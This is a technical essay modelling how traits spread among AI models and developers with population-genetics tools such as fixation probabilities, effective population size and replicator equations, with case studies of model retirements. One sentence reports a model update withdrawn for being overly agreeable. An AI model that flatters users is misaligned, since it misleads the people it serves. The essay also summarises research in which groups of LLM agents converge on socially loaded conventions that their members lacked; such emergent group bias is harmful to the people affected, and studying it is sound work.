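The invariance requires *conservative migration*, which leaves the overall share of carriers unchanged. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* (2024) shows that, for demes of equal size, each deme's total inflow must equal its total outflow. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (2023) finds that, when migration is frequent, a beneficial newcomer has the same chance of taking over as in a single mixed population if these flows balance, and a lower chance if they don't.

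Exchange between AI developers is probably very uneven, because a company can adopt open weights and publish none of its own. In the extreme case, one developer publishes models and imports none, while four others import from it and publish nothing. A useful trait can then take over the market only if it starts with the publisher. If the trait is equally likely to start with any of the five, its probability of taking over falls from 0.091 to 0.018.

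Extinction also breaks the invariance, by an amount that depends on who founds the replacement demes. Suppose each of many demes has 50 individuals, a trait has a 1% advantage, and extinction is ten times as common as migration but both are rare. In a stable population, a trait that starts in one individual would spread to everyone with a probability of about 2%. Barton's formulas give 0.27% if a single individual founds each replacement deme and 1.2% if the founders come from many demes. With founders from many demes, extinction can never reduce the probability by more than half, because the founders compete while they fill the new deme and selection has another chance to act. A new company that tests models from many rivals before choosing therefore preserves more of selection's effect than one that builds its whole range on whichever model it already had.

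### Cooperation when groups split

Subdivision can also help a trait that is costly to its carrier but good for the group. In the model of Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, cooperators pay a cost c to give another member of their group a benefit b. The model then runs as follows:

1. Pick an individual with probability proportional to its fitness, which depends on its payoff.
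2. Add its offspring to the same group.
3. If the group has reached its maximum size, usually remove a random member.
4. Occasionally split the group in two instead, and remove a random other group to make room.

Defectors do better than cooperators inside a mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. When selection is weak and splits are rare, selection favors cooperation if

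b/c > 1 + n/m

where n is the maximum group size and m is now the number of groups. The closest AI counterpart is probably a developer whose models do so well that a spin-off built on them displaces a rival.

This approximation assumes many groups. For a small number of groups, the same steps give 1 + n/(m − 2), which is stricter. The table uses five developers.

| What n counts | n | Required b/c, many-group formula | Required b/c, corrected for five groups |
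|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 200,000 | 40,001 | 66,668 |
| Separately chosen variants | 40 | 9 | 14.3 |
| Distinct lineages | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

In the term n/m, n has to count individuals that can be copied separately, because the term measures how hard it is for cooperators to take over their own group against defectors. Counting every copy makes cooperation look hopeless. If each developer has one lineage, its assistants all cooperate or all defect, so cooperators and defectors don't compete within the group. The general formula then no longer applies, and any benefit larger than the cost is enough to favor cooperation, provided that the assistants deal with others from the same developer.

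*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that in this and similar models, every group competes equally with every other. But developers tend to compete hardest with those selling similar products to the same customers. If a cooperative developer's closest rivals are spin-offs that inherited its cooperative models, much of its advantage over the average developer won't help it, because those rivals have the same advantage.

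### Deme or individual?

A developer can be treated as a single individual if its models are nearly always uniform in the trait when an outside model arrives. *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations* (2021) makes the condition precise. The time between migrations must be much longer than a migrant typically needs to take over its new deme or die out there. *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations* (2026) uses the same simplification and treats each deme as consisting entirely of carriers or non-carriers. For AI developers, the choice can be made as follows:

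1. Count the separate decisions inside the developer about which model to copy. If there is only one, treat the developer as an individual.
2. If there are several, compare the time between outside adoptions with the time that an adopted model needs to spread through the company or disappear. If adoptions are much rarer, treat the developer as an individual.
3. If exchange is so frequent that FST is close to zero, ignore the company boundaries and count variants across the whole market, weighting for unequal contributions.
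4. Otherwise, treat the developer as a deme.

For example, a company might run two models and replace both each year by picking twice at random from the current two, so that the same model can be picked both times. It then takes two years, on average, to settle on one version of a neutral trait. If it adopts an outside model every twenty years, it is effectively an individual. If 40 teams inside the company choose separately, a neutral outside model that eventually takes over needs about 80 releases to do so. With yearly releases, that is 80 years, much longer than the twenty years between adoptions, so the company should almost always contain a mix of versions and be a deme.

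The strength of selection between developers depends on whether each developer makes a single decision or contains many separate choosers. Suppose a model with a 10% advantage has taken over one of five developers. If each developer makes a single decision, the advantage between developers is also 10%, and the model takes over the market with probability 0.24, only slightly above the 0.20 it would have with no advantage. If each developer instead contains 40 separate choosers and adoptions from outside are rare, the advantage compounds inside each developer that receives the model. A developer's switch to the model is then 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, times as likely as a switch away from it, and the model takes over the market with probability 0.98, even though the market still has five individuals.

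## When the number of copies grows, shrinks or is replaced at once

Most of the formulas so far assume a constant population size. But the numbers of running assistants, fine-tuned variants and developers change, sometimes within a single release cycle. One effective size can often still describe the drift over a whole period, but it is lower than the ordinary average of the population sizes over that period.

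If N differs between generations, the 1/N chances that two members share a parent roughly add up, and the constant population with the same total has size

Ne = T / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_T)

where T is the number of generations. This is the *harmonic mean* of the sizes. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* gives the example of a population of 1,000 that fell to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered, and puts its Ne at about 92. Nine generations at 1,000 and one at 10 do give 10/(0.009 + 0.1), or 91.7. The ordinary average is 901. As Sagitov and Jagers note, the harmonic mean is always the lower of the two unless the size never changes.

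A temporary collapse like this is a *bottleneck*, and this one accounts for 92% of the drift across all ten generations. It makes two random members only about a tenth less likely to differ in a neutral trait, but it affects rare variants far more. A variant that 5% of people carry has a 60% chance of disappearing in the generation of ten people.

The same paper uses the Ne of 92 to predict how many variants of a trait will exist if one person in ten invents a new one each generation. It gets 41, compared with 223 for a stable population of 500. The recovered population must have more than 41, because its 1,000 people invent about 100 new variants every generation. The harmonic mean shows how much old variation has survived but leaves out new variation that has appeared since. The paper mentions that culture might recover from a bottleneck much faster than genes do, and the same is probably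 true of AI models, since developers can make new variants quickly.

Steady growth also keeps the harmonic mean well below the ordinary average. Suppose the number of separately chosen models over six releases was 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The ordinary average is 26 and the harmonic mean is 8.3. Two of today's models have a 56% chance of sharing an ancestor within those six releases, and about two-thirds of that chance comes from the first two releases, when there were only 3 and 5 models. Eriksson and colleagues handle changing population sizes by counting each generation as 1/N units of time, so that time passes faster when the population is small. In a large population, this gives the right family tree even where no single Ne would.

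### The retirement of GPT-5.5

Model retirement looks like the most severe bottleneck possible, because a developer switches off millions of instances and replaces them with copies of one successor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired the older GPT-5.2 in June and let existing conversations continue on the matching GPT-5.5 model, which brought GPT-5.5 more users. On July 9, OpenAI began offering a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying users. When a customer called ShaggyBeats complained about the change on OpenAI's forum (*Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*), the reply was that GPT-5.6 Sol now ran the settings for harder questions on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 still answered quick, everyday ones.

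Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported the plan to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex on October 14. OpenAI did so on that date, less than six months after the model's release, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. Businesses could keep using the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and at the end of October two of OpenAI's specialised life sciences products still ran on it.

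The replacement was therefore gradual and incomplete, and more than one model took over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from around the end of October, lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for the free and cheapest plans and GPT-6 as the new default for most paying users. GPT-4o's earlier retirement was also gradual. It left ChatGPT in February 2026, but business customers could keep it inside their customised assistants for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

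For traits in the weights, the old model's instances already counted as one individual, so even a sudden and complete replacement would not have been a fall from millions to one. Entering a million instances for each of nine release cycles and a single successor for the tenth gives a harmonic mean of about 10, but that number is meaningless because it counts instances in the first nine cycles and models in the tenth. The switch is better treated as a shared shock that moves a whole block of users at once.

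The size of that block depends on how many people make their own choice. OpenAI moved everyone whose setting was "Latest" to GPT-6 but did not move users who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose 95% of a million users follow the default and the rest decide separately. The probability that two random users both follow the default is then 0.95², or about 0.90, so the million choices are equivalent to 1/0.90, or about 1.1, independent choices. If half of the users followed the default, the equivalent number would be about four.

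Traits outside the weights can survive a model's retirement almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe how conversations with GPT-5.1 continued automatically on newer models when it left ChatGPT, so their text carried over. If 10,000 customers keep system prompts that ask for flattery after the switch, N for that source of flattery is still 10,000, although the new model may respond to the same words differently.

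A retirement causes a bottleneck when it removes models that people were choosing among. Suppose 200 firms normally build on one another's variants, but a hosting service withdraws all but five of the variants just before one release. Over ten releases, including that one, Ne is 10/(9/200 + 1/5), or about 41. Unlike a herd of cattle, the models could regain some of the lost traits if firms kept their training data and fine-tuned again.

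### Growth without inheritance

When demand doubles, a developer can start twice as many instances from the same file. This enlarges the lineage, but no new inheritance event has occurred because nobody has chosen between versions of a trait in the weights. If all five lineages in a market double, every share stays the same and there are still five separate choices about the next generation.

It is different if the number of fine-tuned variants doubles because twice as many firms each choose a parent. That adds draws to the lottery. A new base model adds a lineage, and it may also add a place from which later models can descend. A report that "the population grew tenfold" could refer to any of these, and only the last two affect drift in the weights. (When two parents produce a thousand variants, the inbreeding and variance effective sizes also disagree, for the reasons given earlier.)

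When the number of running copies falls to zero, a model can still be restarted from its stored file, whereas an animal population with no living members is extinct. Dormant seeds do something similar for plants, though seeds eventually die and a stored file doesn't change. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model overly agreeable, and went back to the previous version, which had lost and regained its users within days. A model is lost as an ancestor only when nobody can or will build on it.

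### A useful variant in a growing market

In 1997, Sarah Otto and Michael Whitlock calculated that a favoured variant is more likely to take over when the population is growing and less likely when it is shrinking. Individuals in a growing population leave more than one successor on average, so fewer new variants die out in the first few generations, when they are most at risk.

Let s be the variant's advantage and g the population's growth rate per generation. A carrier leaves m = (1 + s)(1 + g) successors on average. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance P that its line survives satisfies

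P = 1 − e^(−mP)

When s and g are small, P is roughly 2(s + g), compared with 2s in a population of constant size. The table gives solutions to the equation for a variant with a 10% advantage in a large population.

| Number of individuals | Average successors of a carrier | Chance that the variant survives |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% per release | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| Stays the same | 1.10 | 0.18 |
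| Shrinks by 5% per release | 1.045 | 0.085 |
| Shrinks by 10% per release | 0.99 | 0 |

The value of 0.18 is about twice the Moran process's 0.091 because offspring numbers vary less here. In the last row, the decline never ends, so it would eventually eliminate the rest of the population too.

Even temporary growth raises the variant's chance of surviving. The chance is 0.21 if growth stops after two releases and 0.29 if it stops after ten, by which time the surviving lines usually have enough copies to be unlikely to die out. A single halving of the population right after the variant appears cuts its chance from 0.18 to 0.09, but the same halving fifty releases later would hardly change it.

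Growth does not help a neutral newcomer in this way. Its expected share stays at 1/N, where N is the population size when it appeared, because growth multiplies the other copies just as much. Growth therefore makes selection more effective relative to chance.

These results depend on whether the number of firms or the number of instances is growing. For a useful trait in a new variant, the first row of the table applies if the number of firms choosing a model to fine-tune rises by 10% per release, and the second row applies if the same firms each run 10% more instances.

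### Games that change the size of the population

In the Moran process, a population in which everyone defects is as large as one in which everyone cooperates, and only relative payoffs matter. In real markets, customers can leave if their assistants work badly together, and successful teams of agents can expand.

Anna Melbinger, Jonas Cremer and Erwin Frey (2010) modeled a population whose growth depends on its mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators reproduce more slowly than defectors, but everyone reproduces faster when there are more cooperators. The death rate rises as the population grows, until its size levels off. They found that when populations start small, cooperation can rise for a while before it falls.

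In a simplified example, two random founders start each of four groups. One group is all cooperators, two are mixed and one is all defectors, so half of the founders cooperate. The cooperative group grows to 80, the mixed groups to 60 each and the defectors to 40. Within each mixed group, cooperators fall from 50% to 45%. Yet 134 of the 240 individuals now cooperate, or 56%. The overall share rose because the all-cooperator group grew from a quarter of the population to a third, even though the share did not rise within any group. If every group later levels off at 100 and defectors take over both mixed groups, only 25% of the population will cooperate.

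The effect requires groups small enough to differ by chance. Let p be the extra growth rate of an all-cooperator group relative to an all-defector one, and s the cooperators' disadvantage within a group. With n random founders per group, the overall share of cooperators rises at first if p/n exceeds roughly s. If p is 0.5 and s is 0.05, groups need fewer than about ten founders. A company could meet this condition for habits recorded in its agents' notes if it starts many branches with a handful of agents each, then expands the branches that do well. A manager who surveyed the agents during the expansion might wrongly conclude that cooperation would keep spreading.

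Weini Huang, Christoph Hauert and Arne Traulsen (2015) modelled populations whose size depends on the payoffs of the game their members play. Individuals reproduce, die on their own, or die in competition with another individual, and a higher payoff makes death in competition less likely. In an infinite population, this gives the Lotka–Volterra equations that ecologists use for competing species. In a small population, chance can wipe out everyone, and populations of defectors are more at risk because their low payoffs keep them small.

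Cooperation can make a small group last much longer. Suppose each agent in a group makes one copy of itself per month on average, and has a monthly death rate of 0.5 plus 0.1 for every other agent. Births and deaths balance at six agents, and a group that starts at that size lasts 22 months on average. If cooperation halves the added death rate per other agent to 0.05, the balance is at eleven agents and the group lasts 84 months. If that rate is halved again, the group lasts over a thousand months. Extinction is therefore negligible in a population of hundreds, but it could decide the outcome among a few small groups. For AI agents, the equivalent of extinction would be a customer cancelling the whole project.

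George Constable and colleagues (2016) found that random fluctuations can reverse the direction of selection. In their model, producers make something that helps everyone reproduce, but reproduce slightly more slowly themselves as a result. In an infinite population, non-producers always displace producers. But producers can sustain a larger population, which is harder for one newcomer to take over.

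Suppose non-producers sustain a population of 10 and producers sustain one of 20. If production doesn't slow reproduction, a lone producer takes over the non-producers with probability 1/10, and a lone non-producer takes over the producers with probability 1/20. If production slows reproduction by 2%, the Moran formula gives about 0.091 and 0.060, holding each population at its starting size. The producer still has the better chance, but the two are equal when the slowdown is about 5%. With populations of 1,000 and 2,000, a 2% slowdown leaves the producer with practically no chance, while the non-producer's is 0.02. The slowdown must be roughly 1/N or less, where N is the population size, for the producer to have the better chance. Constable and colleagues found a stronger effect in populations spread over space, where individuals compete in small local groups.

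These probabilities are per newcomer, and the larger population may also generate more newcomers. If the number of new variants is proportional to population size, the costless case becomes a tie, since 10 × 1/10 equals 20 × 1/20. With the 2% cost, the products are 0.91 and 1.20, so non-producers are favored in the long run. Whether the reversal would last in an AI market therefore depends on where new variants come from. If a fixed team of engineers produces them at a steady rate, a larger population does not bring more newcomers.

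### Does compute set a limit?

Ecologists call the population size that an environment can sustain its *carrying capacity*. For AI, this limit is probably set by compute, the hardware and electricity available to run models. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, it said that it would generally keep retiring models "two generations back", and gave as one reason that this "frees up compute", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Models can also compete within one account. On one of OpenAI's plans, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share a weekly allowance, so using one leaves less for the other.

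But hardware limits total computation, and models need very different amounts per instance. Hardware that supports a million instances of one model could support four million of a model that needs a quarter as much. The limit applies to the sum of each model's instances multiplied by its compute per instance, so the number of instances the hardware can support changes with the mix of models. That number also rises whenever the developer buys more hardware, and the limit has no effect while demand is too low to use the existing hardware.

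Deaths don't follow the ecological pattern closely either. In Huang and colleagues' model, individuals with low payoffs are the most likely to die when the population is crowded. A generation-based rule sets a maximum age for every model, however well it does. TechRadar quotes users who considered GPT-5.6 better than its replacements for writing or security research, and one who planned to cancel a subscription over its removal. There is some selection, because low usage has also been a reason for retirement, as with two older models whose removal OpenAI announced in May 2026.

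A limit on instances matters most for traits that instances copy separately, such as habits in their notes. For traits in the weights, the relevant limit is how many different models a developer can train and keep in service. Suppose an assistant learns to give shorter answers, and the same hardware can then run twice as many copies. The trait has raised the carrying capacity, as Constable and colleagues' producers do. But if the developer still chooses one model for all of those copies, the larger number does not protect the trait from replacement. It would help only if the spare compute went to models that other people choose and build on separately.

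## Checking whether infinite-population equations apply

All the corrections so far change the population size used in a finite-population model. If that size is large enough, the replicator equation can replace the finite model. The equation is much easier to use because it ignores chance and gives one prediction for each starting point. In a single market, it can work well for the prompts that 10,000 customers write but fail for the five base models those prompts run on.

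### From single replacements to a smooth curve

Suppose a share x of the population plays strategy A and the rest play B. Their fitnesses are f_A and f_B, and the average fitness is F. Traulsen and colleagues turn the Moran process into an equation roughly as follows:

1. Write down the chance that one replacement raises the number of A players, T⁺ = x(1 − x) f_A/F, and the chance that it lowers the number, T⁻ = x(1 − x) f_B/F.
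2. Treat N replacements, or one full turnover of the population, as one unit of time. Each replacement moves the share by 1/N or leaves it alone.
3. Add up the average changes. They come to T⁺ − T⁻ per turnover.
4. Add up the variances. They come to about (T⁺ + T⁻)/N per turnover.

For large N, this gives

dx/dt = (T⁺ − T⁻) + √((T⁺ + T⁻)/N) × ξ

where ξ is random noise. (Physicists call the first term the drift term, although it comes from selection. What biologists call drift is the second term.)

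If strategy A has a 10% advantage and half the population, selection adds 2.4 percentage points to its share per turnover. The typical random change is 0.07 points in a population of a million and 32 points in a population of five. The effect of selection grows in proportion to time, while the random effect grows with the square root of time, so selection dominates if both strategies last long enough. The two effects are equal after about 880/N turnovers, where N is the population size. That is less than one turnover for a population of 1,000. For a population of five it is 176 turnovers, but a population that small has usually lost one of the strategies after about three.

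When everyone chooses again on the same day, as in the Wright–Fisher process, the noise is smaller by a factor of √2. Starting from 50%, the standard deviation over one generation is 0.0005 for a million individuals and 0.22 for five.

The copying rule determines which replicator equation remains when N is infinite. The Moran process gives x(f_A − F)/F, known as the adjusted replicator equation. Traulsen and colleagues get the standard one, without the division by F, from a rule that needs only local information. One random individual compares its payoff with another's and copies the other with probability

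1/2 + (w/2) × (payoff difference)/(largest possible difference)

where w is the strength of selection. A firm that asks one other firm how its assistant is doing is close to this rule. The imitation rule that Willis and colleagues gave their 512 users also leads to nearly the standard equation, because payoff differences there never exceed 1. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the derivation to any number of strategies and to mutation.

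The choice between the two equations only changes the speed in a single population, but it can matter much more when two populations play against each other. Suppose spammers use one of two tricks and each spam filter looks for one of them. Filters gain from a match and spammers from a mismatch. Under the standard equation, both populations cycle forever at a constant distance from an even mix, while under the adjusted equation they spiral in towards it. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a game with this structure in finite populations. Under the local rule, the populations spiralled outwards at every finite size, until one strategy was in danger of disappearing. Under the Moran process, they spiralled inwards above a critical size and outwards below it. An infinite-population equation can therefore get the direction of change wrong, as well as being imprecise.

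### Hawks and doves among five lineages

The hawk–dove game is a simple case in which the infinite model predicts lasting coexistence. Two bargaining agents want the same delivery slot, worth 1. A hawk insists and a dove gives way. A hawk takes the slot from a dove, two doves get 0.5 each on average, and two hawks fight at a cost of 2 to the loser, which leaves them with −0.5 each on average. (These are the values in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011).) If a share x of agents are hawks, the average payoffs are

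hawk: 1 − 1.5x

dove: 0.5 − 0.5x

Hawks do better than doves when their share of the population, x, is below 0.5, and worse when it is above. The replicator equation therefore predicts that any population that starts with both types will settle at 50% hawks and stay there.

Now suppose that five lineages play this game, two of them hawks, and that every copy in a lineage uses the same strategy. Fitness is 1 plus the average payoff, and the lineages replace one another by the Moran process. The table shows the average time until one strategy dies out, for five lineages and for larger populations that start with equal numbers of hawks and doves.

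| N | Turnovers until one strategy is lost | Same, if the strategies had equal fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 28 | 13 |
| 100 | about 12,000 | 69 |
| 1,000 | more than 10³⁴ | 690 |

With five lineages, the selection that should preserve both strategies makes little difference. If developers replace all five models at every release, one strategy disappears after 7.1 releases on average, compared with 5.7 if the strategies had equal fitness. With 1,000 individuals, neither strategy will disappear in practice. According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), finite populations in such games typically fluctuate around the predicted mix until a large fluctuation eliminates one strategy, which takes exponentially longer as the population size N grows. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*,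 found that fixation is slow when the infinite-population model predicts stable coexistence and fast when at least one strategy is stable on its own.

The size of the fluctuations explains the steep rise in the table. In each turnover, selection removes about a fifth of any departure from 50%, while noise adds new departures. In a population of N, the typical distance from 50% is √(1.25/N), which is 3.5 percentage points when N is 1,000 and 11 when N is 100. For five lineages the formula gives 50 points, which is enough to reach 0% or 100%.

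A long-run average can hide this failure. Suppose that developers rarely change a lineage's strategy, and that they do so one lineage at a time and equally often in each direction. A lone hawk among four dove lineages takes over with probability 0.22, and a lone dove among four hawk lineages with probability 0.25. The market is then all hawks about 47% of the time and all doves about 53% of the time. The average share of hawks over many releases would be close to the predicted 50%, even though the market was hardly ever mixed.

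The infinite model also assumes that hawks and doves belong to one population. If buyers' agents copy only other buyers' agents, and sellers' agents copy only other sellers' agents, the model instead predicts that one side ends up all hawks and the other all doves, unless both sides start with exactly the same share of hawks.

### A guarantee with a time limit

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, put a limit on how far a finite population can stray from the infinite model's prediction. In their model, one randomly chosen individual at a time reconsiders its strategy. Let D be the largest gap between any strategy's actual share and its predicted share at any moment up to time T. For any tolerance ε, and any N that is large enough,

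Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2m e^(−ε²cN)

Here m is the number of shares that can vary independently, which is 1 when there are two strategies. The probability of a large error therefore falls exponentially as the population grows. But c depends on T. Their proof gives

c = e^(−2λT) / (8TΓ)

where λ measures how strongly a small change in the shares can alter the expected direction of change, and Γ comes from the size of a single step. A small early error can grow by a factor of up to e^(λT), so a longer period needs a much larger population for the same guarantee.

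For the hawk–dove game above, λ is 1 and Γ is about 2.2. To guarantee an error below 5 percentage points with 99% probability, the bound requires about 280,000 individuals over one turnover and about 180 trillion over ten. The bound is far too cautious to serve as a practical threshold, since about 1,600 individuals would be enough for one turnover starting from 50%. It is still useful because it proves that the approximation works for a whole class of games and copying rules, and it shows what the approximation depends on.

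No finite population size N guarantees that the prediction will hold forever. Benaïm and Weibull note that if individuals only imitate one another and never reintroduce an unused strategy, every finite population ends with a single strategy, with probability one. This is consistent with the bound, which holds over a fixed period if the population is large enough for that period. They also show that a large population that comes close to a stable mix stays near it for a time that grows at least exponentially with N, so the eventual loss of strategies may matter little in practice for large populations, but it is the main thing that happens in a population of five.

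The proof also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the shares change. The textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists three conditions for this kind of approximation: a finite time span, enough agents, and a low enough probability that any one agent revises its strategy at a given step. Release days can violate the last condition even when millions of customers choose separately. Suppose 60% of assistants are hawks, and on release day every customer switches to whichever strategy did better in the last cycle. They all choose doves, then all choose hawks at the next release, and the market keeps alternating without approaching 50% hawks.

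### Three jobs for one number

N does three jobs in these models, and an AI market may need a different number for each.

The effective population size determines how large random changes tend to be. For the strategies of the five lineages, it is about five, before accounting for shared updates.

Instances of one model do not mutate, so the supply of new variants depends on how many firms fine-tune models, not on how many instances they run. If 200 firms each have a 1% chance per release of producing a new bargaining style, they will produce an average of two each time they all release a model. Textbook models multiply the population size N by a mutation rate, so for a million instances and a rate of one in a thousand, they would predict 1,000 new variants per generation.

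The replicator equation has no supply of new variants. Versions with mutation assume that every possible variant is always present in some tiny amount. Suppose that an improvement with a 10% advantage appears once in ten releases among five lineages, and that each time it appears it has a 0.24 probability of taking over. The wait for one that succeeds is about 42 releases, whereas the equation with mutation would have the improvement spreading from the first release.

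**The exclusion of self-play.** An individual normally can't play against itself, so finite models leave it out of its own list of opponents. If i of N individuals play A, and A earns a against another A and b against a B, the average payoff to A is

[a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

The correction is negligible in a large population but can be substantial in a small one. If five companies run one bargaining agent each, a lone hawk never meets another hawk. Applying the correction to the hawk–dove game moves the balance point from 50% hawks to 70%, and the chance that two hawks among five eventually take over rises from 0.40 to 0.52.

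Five lineages with 200,000 copies each are different, because copies of the same lineage meet each other. Each copy can meet every copy except itself, so N should be one million for payoffs but still five for noise. The table of survival times above therefore includes games between copies of the same lineage. A standard simulation with N set to 5 would leave these games out and make hawks look more successful than they are.

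### Kimura's formula

Between exact calculations for small populations and the replicator equation for infinite ones, there is a widely used approximation that Motoo Kimura published in 1962. It gives the probability u(p) that a trait with a constant advantage s takes over from a starting share p:

u(p) = (1 − exp(−2 Ne s p)) / (1 − exp(−2 Ne s))

It follows from the same two terms as before. Per generation, selection changes p by s p(1 − p) on average, and drift adds a variance of p(1 − p)/Ne. As p wanders, the trait's chance of eventual success must stay the same on average, which requires

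s p(1 − p) u′ + p(1 − p) u″/(2Ne) = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves u″ = −2Ne s u′. The only solution with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 is Kimura's formula. As s approaches zero, it becomes u(p) = p, the neutral result.

The derivation treats p as changing smoothly, although with five individuals it changes in steps of 20 percentage points. The formula is surprisingly accurate when the advantage is small. The table compares the formula with exact results for one newcomer in a Wright–Fisher population of five.

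| Newcomer's fitness | Exact probability | Kimura's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% higher | 0.283 | 0.287 |
| Twice as high | 0.77 | 0.86 |

For a Moran population of five, Ne is about 2.5, and the formula gives 0.242 for the 10% advantage. The exact value is 0.240.

A wrong input can cause a larger error than the approximation does. Among the ten assistants with an effective size of 2.8, a newcomer starts with a share of 1/10, and a 10% advantage gives it a 0.13 probability of fixation. Using the census size of ten for Ne would give 0.21. The formula also assumes that the share changes in small steps, so it can be badly wrong under sweepstakes reproduction.

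Kimura's formula also shows when the replicator equation is good enough for a useful trait. The replicator equation predicts that the trait will always succeed, while Kimura's formula gives a chance of failure of roughly exp(−2 Ne s p). This chance is below 1% when Ne × s × p is greater than about 2.3. For a trait with a 10% advantage (s = 0.1) and a fifth of the market (p = 0.2), that requires an effective size of at least 115.

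### Two words and up to thousands of agents

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, looked for the size at which groups of language model agents start to follow an infinite-population equation. Their agents play a naming game, in which they have to agree on one of two words:

1. Two random agents each choose a word without seeing the other's choice.
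2. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
3. Each agent records both choices in a memory that holds its last five games.
4. The next random pair plays, and this continues until the group agrees or has gone through 1,000 rounds of N games each.

The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a larger group. Agents start with empty memories. The researchers tested eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his", with four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each group contained copies of only one model.

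Running thousands of agents directly would have been expensive. An agent's choice depends only on its memory, which has 1,365 possible states, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state and simulated the groups from these tables. Their preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports a check of this method using Phi-4 and a shorter memory. The tables differed significantly from the model's real answers in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

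Groups often had different preferences from their members. At a group size of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

In every case where the group could agree, a larger group made one of the words more likely to win. Flint and colleagues call it the strong word. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", and its groups settled on "African" with these probabilities:

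| Group size | Probability of "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

In small groups, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. Either word can win, although initial preferences affect the odds. In groups of intermediate size, early luck is seldom enough, so some runs still finish quickly but others stay mixed for a long time. The typical time to agreement grows with the logarithm of the group size. Above a critical size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the strong word.

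The critical size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". These results don't establish a general threshold for language model agents, because the critical size can vary greatly with the words used, even for a single model.

The infinite-population equation that large groups follow tracks memories rather than words:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

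Here x_k is the share of agents with memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. For most combinations of model and word pair, only agreement on the strong word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable and the starting point determines which word the group adopts. The equation also explains the exceptions. With "less" and "more", neither form of agreement is stable for Llama, so large Llama groups remain mixed, although small groups can still agree by chance.

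These patterns persisted when the researchers changed the scoring, the length of memory and the randomness of the models' answers. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences grew stronger with group size. The researchers did not establish whether the reversals also persist.

### Ten thousand agents, one lineage

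Each of these groups has a population size of one for traits in the weights. Nobody copies or replaces a model during the game, and no model competes with another. N is the number of agents, which have separate memories and make separate random choices. Ten thousand copies of one model can therefore closely follow an infinite-population equation for a convention stored in memory, but this is not evidence that the equation works for a trait in the weights.

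Fortuna and Bertalanič found that random word choice added little independence when instances of one model answered the same question separately. Random word choice matters much more in a small naming group, because each choice enters another agent's memory and influences that agent's next choice.

The convention a large group settles on is predictable, but the prediction applies to only one model. Groups of GPT-4o or Llama tended to settle on "his", and groups of Qwen or Phi-4 on "her", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Suppose that 1,000 companies each run a separate group of GPT-4o agents that choose between "White" and "African". If each group has three members, about 600 groups will settle on "African". If each has 1,000 members, practically all the groups will. Larger groups reduce the randomness within each company, but they also remove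 the differences between companies. If the companies instead use five lineages, the mix of conventions in the market depends mostly on which lineages they pick, and the randomness in those picks depends on the number of separate decisions about models.

Replacing the model changes the equation for every agent at once, but the convention may survive. In the preprint's calculations for Qwen, agreement on "his" and agreement on "her" are both stable. A large group that settled on "his" under GPT-4o should therefore keep it after a switch to Qwen, if the agents keep their memories. A new Qwen group with empty memories would probably choose "her".

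Flint and colleagues leave groups that mix several models to future work, and such groups may behave differently. They also let every agent meet every other, whereas most real agents deal with a limited set of partners.

### Choosing the equation

The following steps decide whether the replicator equation will do for a given trait:

1. Find the effective population size for the copying of that trait. If updates hit whole lineages at once, use the smaller population that matches the total noise.
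2. Choose a period of T generations and a tolerance ε for the trait's share. If Ne is below T/(4ε²), random changes will typically exceed the tolerance, so use a finite model. For ten releases and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, Ne must be at least 1,000.
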